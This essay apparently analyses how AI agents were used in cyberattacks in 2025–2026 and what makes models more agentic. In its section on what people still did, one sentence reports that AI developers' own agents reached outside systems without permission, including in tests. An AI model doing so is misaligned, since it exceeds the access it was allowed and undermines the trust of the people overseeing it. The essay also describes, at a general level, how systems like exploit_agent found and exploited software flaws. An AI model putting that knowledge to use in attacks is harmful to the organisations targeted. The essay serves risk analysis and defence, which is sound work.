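No single company can now stop the use of ARTEX, whereas in 2025 Anthropic could also respond to the espionage campaign by banning the accounts involved. ARTEX works with models from many companies, and the FBI found that attackers mostly used cheap Chinese ones with no observable safeguards against this kind of request. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies stayed in circulation.

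### Google's report of 16 November 2026

Three days after the FBI's alert, Google revised its September finding, saying it had now identified attackers using AI to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that the claim was based on a server an attacker had left exposed. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI models and studied updates to popular web applications. The system tried to infer which flaw each update fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it at sites that might not have installed the update.

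The same server held data stolen from victims, along with small programs for use after a break-in. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google's words about this attack, as quoted in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), cover only finding and exploiting flaws. They don't establish whether the agents or a person ran the programs for the later stages. The article nevertheless claims that no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion", and some reporters described the attack as completely autonomous.

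Google also relied on what it found on a computer, whereas Fagerland had watched agents at work. As NDTV points out, Google did not name the operator, say how many organisations the attacks affected, or show that any of the data was stolen using an exploit the system had written. One comment in the files called the system a "pilot", which may mean that the operator was still testing it.

Google also expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, or between February and May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that the era has already arrived, unless "autonomous" in the announcement refers only to some stages of an attack. NDTV notes that Google sells security products and promoted them alongside the findings. This may explain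 why the announcement goes further than the report, though it is no reason to dismiss the research.

Exploit_agent's design is a further reason not to treat it as the most advanced case on record. A system can run unattended without being very agentic, as Chan and colleagues showed with their factory robots. According to its published description, exploit_agent follows a fixed sequence in which it compares two versions of some code, finds the flaw, writes the exploit and runs it. The models may have had plenty of freedom within each step, but the sequence resembles what Anthropic's engineers call a workflow. The agents on Cairn received more human instruction about their targets but seem to have made more of their own decisions about what to do next, which makes Fagerland's case more informative about whether AI systems can act over many steps.

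### What people still did

The table places the main cases on the four levels.

| Case | Level | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations (August 2025) | Operator | Directed the operation | Anthropic's investigation |
| Espionage against about 30 targets (November 2025) | Operator | Chose targets and approved the removal of data | Anthropic's investigation |
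| Exploit for an unknown flaw (May 2026) | Assistant | Planned the campaign around it | Google's analysis |
| Credential theft in under six hours (September 2026) | Operator | Set the goal and supplied the agents' instructions | Google's incident response |
| Over 1,200 websites (October 2026) | End-to-end for the break-ins, operator for the theft | Chose the type of target and sketched tactics | Live observation, with a few victims confirming |
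| ARTEX campaigns (November 2026) | At least operator | Stated objectives; further involvement unclear | FBI alert and security companies' counts |
| exploit_agent (November 2026) | Operator, with two stages unattended | Set up the system; role after a break-in unclear | Files on an exposed server |

In every row, people chose the goal, as they would even with an end-to-end agent. It is more informative to ask whether they kept other tasks because the agents couldn't do them or because they preferred to do them themselves. A state-linked group might insist on approving the removal of data to keep control of a sensitive operation, however capable the model was. We could then infer very little from the group's involvement about what Claude could have done alone.

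Difficulty checking results looks more like a real limitation. After developers fixed two flaws in widely used software on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, but Help Net Security reports that they did not work. An attacker who can't tell a working exploit from a broken one wastes time, although an agent that tests its own work can discard many of the failures. Turning access into money also remained largely a human job, though one of the other hackers Fagerland observed had tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

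In other cases, nobody chose the target. According to the Reuters report, AI developers' own agents reached outside systems without permission during 2026, including in tests.

### Familiar weaknesses and visible attacks

Google says the new systems have not made attackers more inventive. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of its Threat Intelligence Group, is quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* as saying that they are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". An organisation that installs updates promptly and protects its passwords has therefore closed many of the openings that these agents look for. But it has less time to install each update when a system like exploit_agent starts work as soon as the update appears.

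The agents also leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect, according to Google, which says they currently "trade stealth for velocity". This is a serious problem for a spy who needs to stay inside one network for months, or for anyone attacking an organisation with a competent security team, but it hardly matters to an attacker who wants to raid many poorly monitored shops. The FBI warns that intrusions can finish before defenders have coordinated a response, so even a competent team may not stop an attack it detects.

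Given these limits, the record shows only that by autumn 2026 agents could break into ordinary, weakly defended websites with very little human direction. The 2025 expectation that this was further off no longer holds for such sites. But Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind serious attacks on power grids and water systems, and none of the cases described here is a confirmed attack on either.

The way investigators found the cases also skews the record. Fagerland and Google both relied on attackers who had carelessly left their own systems open to the internet. More careful groups would not appear in this kind of evidence, and they are probably also best able to make their agents hard to detect.

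## The view that capable agents need not mean catastrophic attacks

AI agents helped attackers break into hundreds of organisations in 2026. The published cases led to stolen data and credentials, but none led to mass deaths or a failed power grid. Some researchers expect this pattern to continue. They accept that agents are capable, but doubt that lack of capability was ever the main thing preventing catastrophic attacks.

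The best-known sceptics are Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists from Princeton University. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as something like "a separate species". They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. Their follow-up post, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. Kapoor was still presenting the case in 2026, when Authors Alliance advertised a public conversation with him (*Future Knowledge live recording*).

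Security specialists have made narrower arguments of the same kind. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited software flaws at an unprecedented rate. In *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* (2026), Mohammad Ahmad of West Virginia University accepted that the model was a threat but denied that it changed the basic rules of cybersecurity.

### Ability and power

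Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, an AI code editor is an innovation, and diffusion is the slow process of people adopting such products and adapting to them. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and says testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

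Applied to attacks, this view suggests a distinction between ability and power. Ability is what a system can do when someone sets it up properly. Power is how much it can change the world, which also depends on whether it has access to the target, whether anyone deploys it for that purpose, and how much resistance it meets. An agent that can disrupt a simulated control system has no power over a real one it cannot reach, and little power over one whose staff notice the problem and run the machinery by hand. A test score alone is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous an agent is.

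The distinction between ability and power is less reassuring if attackers can turn one into the other quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical fields such as medicine to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit the speed. Criminals need no approval and lose very little when a tool fails. Attackers were using ARTEX by the month after its release. For an attacker with a few thousand dollars, access and deployment now look like weak barriers, so the sceptics' case has to rest mostly on resistance.

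In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but objects that this doesn't show that they will stay gradual or that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection seems logically right, though it gives no reason to expect a sudden change.

### Defenders have the same tools

An agent that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's maker. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that agents can act as "friendly attackers", which look for weaknesses before criminals do and then help to write, test and install the repairs. AI companies have started programmes, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, to give trusted defenders this kind of help. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which those two companies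 and four others support, so he has some interest in the conclusion. But software makers do have advantages, because they can search their own code before release and one repair can protect every customer who installs it.

The history of software security gives this view some support. *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing*, by the security company TrustedSec, recalls how design changes made whole classes of attack uneconomical. For example, browser makers removed plugins that nobody could defend, and Microsoft kept adding protections to Windows until exploiting it became harder and more expensive. Attackers then turned to abusing ordinary features that businesses could not switch off. Defenders have thus beaten particular methods many times without ending attacks, which is roughly what the sceptics would predict for AI as well.

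But a repair protects only those who install it. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that better security at the top "does not trickle down" and that a long tail of systems will stay unpatched for years. He also thinks a single round of improvements cannot restore stability while attackers' tools improve exponentially, though he hopes the next generation of AI defences will. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, thinks attackers currently have the advantage because they can scan thousands of systems for the same weakness while defenders fix devices one at a time.

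Fairly careful organisations lose most from faster attacks. Suppose attackers take *A* days to turn a published update into a working attack, and an organisation takes *D* days to install the update. The organisation is vulnerable for *D* − *A* days, or not at all if it installs the update first. If agents cut *A* from 30 days to one, a company that takes two weeks to update goes from no exposure to 13 days of it. A water utility that takes a year goes from 335 days to 364. The utility was already vulnerable nearly all the time, so any protection it had came from attackers' lack of interest.

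Small utilities often can't do much better. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security company iCounter describes a water utility where one person looks after everything from email to the computers that run the treatment plant. He sells security services, but the description is plausible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar complaint about much larger organisations in *Cyber chief*, which blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of the incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

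Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory that safety-critical institutions adopt AI slowly implies that power stations, hospitals and waterworks will be slow to adopt AI defences. Attackers face no such delay. The argument that defenders have the same tools is therefore fairly convincing for browser makers and large companies, which employ people to use them, but weak for small public services unless someone else pays. The US government has begun to pay for such work through Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot to find and fix weaknesses at facilities in Texas.

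### Capable actors who hold back

Governments can already do enormous damage but mostly don't. In a speech prepared for 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British critical infrastructure and is best placed to do so. China has repeatedly denied such accusations, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Britain's grid still works, however. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that top virologists have shown similar restraint.

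Willingness to carry out a catastrophic attack seems scarcer than the skill to do it. States fear retaliation, criminals want victims who can pay, and scientists have moral objections and careers to protect. If so, giving more people the skill might raise the risk less than Hendrycks and Hiscott fear.

But the record of restraint is too short to support that conclusion for a much larger group. Suppose that 300 virologists had the necessary skill for 30 years and none attacked, giving 9,000 person-years without an attack. By a standard statistical rule, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate per person is about 3 divided by the number of person-years, or 1 in 3,000. Among a million people, a rate that high would mean more than 300 attempts a year. The true rate could be far lower, even for the general public, but the virologists' record is not enough to show that. Most people with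 these skills today also have employers or governments that can punish them, unlike a group such as Aum Shinrikyo.

State restraint also depends on politics. Iran has stepped up its cyber operations against Western targets, particularly since US and Israeli airstrikes began in February 2026, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, describes disruption and financial losses after hackers affiliated with Iran interfered with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. States seem to refrain from the worst attacks while carrying out lesser ones, but they may be less restrained in a war, so the argument from restraint is strongest for governments at peace.

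### One hard target or many easy ones

The hacker who targeted online shops could fail at most of them and still succeed. An attacker who wants to black out a region has to bring down particular sites, probably several at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of bringing down all *k* sites is *s*^*k*. Even with a generous 50% chance per site, the chance of bringing down five sites is only about 3%. Repeated attempts help this attacker much less than they helped the hacker, because the sites have to fail together and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

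AI models may also perform poorly on industrial systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos was strongest on widely used software, which it had seen most often in training, and weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos stalled on a simulated industrial network. These findings cover only one model, and its successors may do better.

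In the same article, security researchers David Lie and Bruce Schneier reply that a model that fails to attack an industrial system by itself may succeed when used by someone who knows that kind of system well, such as a former plant engineer. The two together would be more dangerous than either alone. This would be an operator-level attack, so an attack on infrastructure might come before fully autonomous attacks.

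The second reply is that an attacker may not need a hard target, because the harm from attacking many easy ones could add up. The Center for AI Safety summarises an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, of why American wastewater systems have become more attractive targets. Each facility serves a small area, so disrupting one was rarely worth a skilled hacker's time, and attacking them all would have taken far too much labour. Meserole also expects automation to make small, poorly defended operators worth attacking.

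If an attempted attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, it pays on average only when the target is worth more than *c*/*s* to the attacker. If human hackers spend $5,000 on each attempt and succeed one time in ten, they need targets worth more than $50,000. If agents cut the cost to $5 with the same success rate, they need targets worth more than $50. A hostile state would value disruption instead of money, but the same calculation applies.

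It is less clear whether many small attacks would amount to a catastrophe. A hundred towns having to boil their water for a few days would be a serious nuisance, roughly a hundred times as harmful as one town doing so. But the harm grows faster than the number of towns if they depend on the same people for repairs. Suppose a country has ten specialist teams, each of which takes four days to restore a site. They could restore ten sites in four days, but a hundred would take them 40 days, leaving some towns without a working system for over a month. The sceptics are probably right that a targeted regional blackout is much harder to cause than a hundred small break-ins, but the break-ins could still be very harmful if they happened at once.

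### What AI did in the infrastructure attacks of 2026

Something like this happened in 2026. From 26 July, hackers attacked water and wastewater facilities in about a dozen US states. Ynetnews reports "dozens" of affected facilities, with flooding and falling water pressure in some places and advice to boil drinking water in others. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter puts the number of facilities at more than 100.

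In the same month, a cyberattack forced a British power plant offline for four days, The Telegraph later reported. LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* quotes a government spokesperson who confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but said the wider system was never at risk. One government source called the site "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity. The Telegraph linked the hackers to Iran and suggested they may have wanted to show what they could do.

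On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA said in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against poorly protected industrial controllers with known weaknesses. They did not name the hackers.

| Activity | Reported effect | Suspected actor | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with US controllers (advisory updated in July) | Disruption and financial losses | Hackers affiliated with Iran | Not established |
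| Attacks on US water facilities (from 26 July) | Flooding, low pressure and boil-water advice in some places | Iran, according to unnamed US officials | Not established |
| Attack on a small UK generator (July) | Four days offline, no effect on the wider supply | Hackers linked to Iran | Not established |
| Campaign against US controllers (August advisory) | Reconnaissance and preparation | Not named | Wrote scripts |

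Official evidence of AI use exists only for the August campaign. The AI wrote scripts, which is assistant-level work, since people chose the targets and presumably ran the operation. The agencies still consider its use important because AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time such attacks require. They also think the hackers were probably preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later.

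The Center for AI Safety presents the British attack as part of the same AI-assisted wave as the American ones. The link between them comes from experts who told Axios that one Iran-backed group was reasonably likely to be behind both. Even if it was, that would not prove that the hackers used AI in Britain. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said that "nothing has been released about how this happened", in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026).

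If hackers attacked dozens of waterworks without AI, the cost of human labour was protecting small utilities less than the economic argument assumes. If they used AI and investigators haven't said so, the attacks are the best example supporting that argument so far. Small incidents may also go unrecorded. The British government source said generators have to report cyber activity only above certain thresholds, and that this site was far below them.

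### Evidence that would settle the disputes

Evidence alone can't settle the whole disagreement, because whether to call AI "normal" is largely a choice of words, and how much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster depends on values as well as probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk, as oliviahelens summarises it, and they think drastic measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. Their opponents could agree with them about helping small utilities and still disagree on the rest.

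The remaining disputes are about facts, and each side should be willing to say in advance what would change its mind.

| Question | Evidence for the sceptics | Evidence against them |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly does ability become power? | Agents master realistic simulated control systems, but years pass before attackers use them on real ones | Attackers do so within months |
| Do defenders keep up? | Attempts multiply while serious incidents stay level | Serious incidents rise too, especially at small operators |
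| Is skill the scarce ingredient? | Severe attacks still come only from groups that already had the skill | Investigators trace them to novices |
| Do small attacks add up? | Sites recover separately within days | Simultaneous failures overwhelm repair teams or spread to other services |

There is already some evidence for both sides on defence. Horne said in April 2026 that the number of nationally significant incidents in Britain had stayed "fairly steady", at about four a week according to LBC. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI were launching more than twice as many attacks as before. If both are right, the increase in attacks had not yet led to a rise in serious incidents in Britain, although the hackers may have been targeting other countries. In November, Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

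The NCSC's next annual figures should help, but only if the NCSC counts incidents in the same way. ITPro reports 80 nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2026, or fewer than two a week, so the weekly figure may use a different definition.

The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit British critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. An attack that locked a few computers at a small electricity generator might fulfil that forecast, so the sceptics could accept it without giving up their view. They would have much more trouble explaining a long regional outage if agents had carried out most of the attack.

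## What makes a model more agentic

Agents were breaking into real companies by autumn 2026, about a year and a half after models failed to get through a simulated network without help. Models already knew many of the individual techniques in early 2025, so extra knowledge probably explains only a small part of the change.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) divides the ability to do a long task into knowledge, planning and execution, where execution means carrying out the planned steps without a mistake, and tests execution by itself. Each model received a list of common words with a number for each. It then received one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the numbers. The task requires no planning, and the list supplies all the knowledge. When it had to answer immediately, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, almost always got the first sum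 right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. A model with this weakness would presumably also lose track of a computer network, even if it knew a lot about hacking.

### The arithmetic of reliability

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 32-step task with probability 0.9³², or 3.4%, if the steps are independent and it can't retry any of them. To have a 50% chance of completing the task, it would need to get each step right 97.9% of the time.

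Sinha and colleagues turn this calculation around to find the longest task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. With a success rate of *p* per step, the number of steps is about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance at about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. A model's scores on short questions can therefore seem to have stopped improving while it is still getting much better at long tasks.

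Retrying failed steps can help even more. If the agent notices every failure and retries the step once, with the same 90% chance of success, both attempts fail only 1% of the time. The agent then completes 0.99³², or 72.5%, of the 32-step tasks without getting better at any single attempt.

More generally, if the agent recovers from a failed step with probability *r*, its success rate per step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. The table shows how recovery affects an agent that gets 90% of steps right on the first attempt. The middle two recovery rates come from studies of real agents, though neither study measured *r* exactly.

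| Chance of recovering from a failed step | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3.4% |
| 16% | 91.6% | 6.0% |
| 52% | 95.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 72.5% |

All these figures assume that steps are independent, which is often false, partly because errors can cause more errors. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes later, and making the model larger didn't fix this. If errors compound this way, performance over many steps would be worse than the table suggests.

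When failures cluster in particular tasks, however, an agent completes more long tasks than its average success rate per step would suggest. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and only 80% of the steps right in the other half. Its average is still 90% per step, but it completes about 50% of the 32-step tasks, instead of the 3.4% it would complete if every step had a 90% chance of success. An attacker who can choose among many targets benefits from this clustering, because the agent will succeed against the easy ones.

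A retry also helps only if there is a real chance of a different result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now its success rate over repeated runs of the whole task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents can both succeed in 50% of their runs overall but benefit differently from retries. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a 97% chance of completing any given task at least once in five attempts. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest gains nothing by trying again.

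Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Inconsistency is a serious fault in an agent that handles a company's payments, but it hinders an attacker much less, because the attacker can run the agent again.

### Noticing and repairing errors

The retry calculation assumes that agents notice every failure, which is probably its least realistic part. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 (52%) without help. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It recognised the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

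Newer models seem to recover from their errors more often. On desktop tasks, three models recovered from about 46% to 66% of their errors. The oldest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's latest model in March 2025, appears to have the lowest rate. But GPT-5 recovered from only 33% of its errors on a separate set of web tasks, so the rate also depends on the tasks and the scaffold.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) found much lower recovery rates in *SecondChance*. They saved 129 points at which an agent had just made an error, then had other models continue from there. The best of the 12 models recovered completely in 16% of cases, and in only 27% even when it was given an explanation of the error and guidance on repairing it.

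Many of these errors were hard to notice because the software reported success. If an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the phone company's system confirms that roaming is on. In one group of tasks, 84 continuations passed the test for completing the task, but 40 of those left the original error in place, and some of them left a duplicate payment.

The two studies define recovery differently. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the agent gets past it, even if it never diagnosed the problem. Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent undoes the error and finishes the task. In some tasks the agent must also tell the user what went wrong, which a criminal wouldn't need. Dokme and colleagues also included at least 15 errors that no available action could fix. The 16% figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of *r*, while 52%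 may be too high for tasks in which errors are silent.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, give further evidence that error visibility matters. They built software that reports errors to the model in a new message and keeps the failed exchange in view. When errors were explicit, this raised success rates by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. There was no measured gain on 24 tasks that included both visible failures and silently corrupted data, but a test that small could easily miss a modest gain.

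### Planning, memory and tools

An agent plans by dividing a goal into smaller ones, ordering them and revising the order as results come in. One way to encourage this is to have the model write a plan before it can use any tools, then start afresh with that plan. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared this method with the ordinary agent loop and with a third scaffold that divides the work between roles. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On the harder questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the written plan, scoring 17 percentage points higher than with its worst scaffold.

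Starace switched off the models' private reasoning, where current models normally do much of their planning. The ordinary loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds. The benefit of a separate plan may be smaller in normal use.

An agent needs memory to carry out a plan. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a clear example. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long.

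When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced old history with a summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted a better score, but the explanation is convincing because the model itself had not changed.

Tools determine what an agent can do with its plan. The most flexible is probably the command line, which lets an agent run other programs, including ones it writes itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on fixing faults and adding features in real software projects. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, solved 95.6% of the 642 tasks with a command line alone. Two scaffolds with additional tools for reading, searching and editing files raised this by only about one percentage point. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, solved 99.4%. Some models may have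 memorised solutions, because the projects and their fixes were public before the models' release. Still, a lack of specialised tools no longer seems to hold agents back on this kind of work.

### Training, computation and teamwork

Language models first learn by predicting how a text continues. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this causes errors to spread, because a history full of errors is likely to continue with more. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model can therefore learn to correct a mistake when doing so leads to success.

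Earlier errors did not make later ones more likely in the Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In another version of the test, where the model received many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. Reasoning models are trained differently and also do more computation before they answer, so these comparisons can't show how much each difference contributed.

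Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will recover well from errors in longer tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired only 18.7% of its faulty steps in two sets of tasks that required many tool requests. It proposes including examples of successful recovery in the reinforcement learning, so that the model practises correcting its errors.

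Additional computation helps because a model can write out intermediate results and build on them. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432. But running a model several times in parallel and taking the most common answer hardly helped, according to Sinha and colleagues. Parallel attempts are more useful to an attacker with many targets, like the hacker who used Cairn, because the attacker can succeed even if most attempts fail.

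Several agents can also divide a task, so that each has less to remember and one can check another's work. In Starace's third scaffold, one role planned, another acted and a third judged the progress. On the harder questions, this arrangement beat the ordinary loop for the Claude models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A team therefore doesn't always outperform a single agent, at least when the same model plays every role.

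### How much the scaffold matters

Several of these abilities can come from either the model or the scaffold, which makes it hard to say what a model can do by itself. The tools that models needed on simulated networks in March 2025 came from *Incalmo* (Singer et al., 2025), which added a layer of higher-level commands between the model and the network. With this layer, even smaller models succeeded in most of the 40 test networks, and the layer made more difference than model size.

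The scaffold still made a large difference to one of the strongest models of 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, compares two scaffolds for OpenAI's newest model. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended in July. The best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other. Those two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but the gap is at least as striking when the amount is the same.

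| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning more than tripled Astra's score when the scaffold discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but made almost no difference when the scaffold kept it. In the first case, Astra probably used much of the computation to rediscover what it had already worked out. More reasoning did not always raise the score, since Astra scored higher on the standard scaffold with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with low effort.

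Scaffolds matter much less in some other tests. When Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, although one model's success rate still differed by 7.5 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) suggests that the effect of scaffolds on coding tasks has shrunk over time. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

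The scaffold's effect probably won't disappear everywhere as models improve. On the harder GAIA questions, the strongest Claude model's score varied most across scaffolds, by 28 percentage points, although Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that the choice of scaffold barely changes how models rank on a test of reproducing scientific results, but can change the ranking greatly on a test of using websites.

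A plausible explanation is that a scaffold helps most when it supplies something the model lacks. Developers have trained recent models extensively on coding with a command line, so a simple scaffold already suits them. A model that can't retain its own reasoning gains a lot from a scaffold that stores it.

A poor result on a test of dangerous abilities may reflect the limits of the scaffold more than those of the model. A company can release a model that failed at a long attack in testing, and someone else can then publish a scaffold that lets it succeed. Cairn and ARTEX were both free to download, and attackers used them with models that others had built.

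### Fast and slow feedback

The retry calculation also leaves out the effort of noticing and correcting a failure. In software, this takes very little effort because an agent can run the tests again. Dan and colleagues found that the open-weight models they studied had roughly twice the odds of solving a task when they ran tests after the last edit. This is a correlation, although the analysis controlled for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run.

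Retries can take far longer in a laboratory. In the 32-step example, an agent with a 90% success rate has to retry about three steps on average. If each retry takes a minute, the task takes about three minutes longer. If each retry requires growing new material for two weeks, the task takes over six weeks longer, and an agent that thinks faster does little to shorten this wait. Each retry also uses up supplies.

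Ambiguous results may be a bigger problem than slow ones. If a living sample dies, the cause could be a handling mistake, a bad batch of material or chance. Even if it survives, an earlier mistake may not have shown yet.

Suppose a new model is better at correcting failures, so its retries work 90% of the time instead of 50%. First attempts again succeed 90% of the time. The table compares the model's success over 32 steps in two settings. The proportions are invented, and only the comparison matters.

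| Failures the agent notices | Retries work 50% of the time | Retries work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 19% | 72.5% |
| One in five | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The same improvement adds more than 50 percentage points in the first setting and less than two in the second. In this simple model, an agent can correct only the errors it notices. The 2025 judgement was that better agency would bring serious cyberattacks closer. The model's result is a reason to expect better agency to help less with the physical part of biological work.

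If errors show up only at the end, the agent has to repeat the whole task. At a 3.4% success rate, it needs about 29 runs on average to succeed once. An attacker who pays a few dollars per run could afford that, but it would be impractical for someone who needs three months in a laboratory each time.

Mistakes in a laboratory are also often irreversible, because nobody can undo the contamination of a sample or recover a used reagent the way a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. Software agents sometimes make irreversible mistakes too. In the cases where Dokme and colleagues could establish exactly when repair became impossible, it was as soon as the agent took the faulty action.

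Cyber and biology each include some tasks with quick, clear feedback and others with slow, ambiguous feedback. In biology, designing something on a computer can give quick feedback, and automated laboratories may shorten some of the waits. In cyber, a defended network can block an intruder after one failed attempt, and the intruder may not learn why it failed. Clear feedback is therefore easiest to get from software that the attacker can copy and test privately, and from badly monitored sites like the ones that agents raided in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that physical constraints and specialised equipment would remain significant barriers even as models improved at knowledge and reasoning. Slow and ambiguous feedback makes those barriers harder for a more agentic model to overcome.

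### What agents still do badly

Agents have trouble with unclear feedback even when all the work happens on a computer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed what it had written.

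The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The engineering went better than expected, since nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the study that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Poor planning was part of the problem. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, often because of small, inconclusive experiments, and neither had spent half of its budget for model use by the end.

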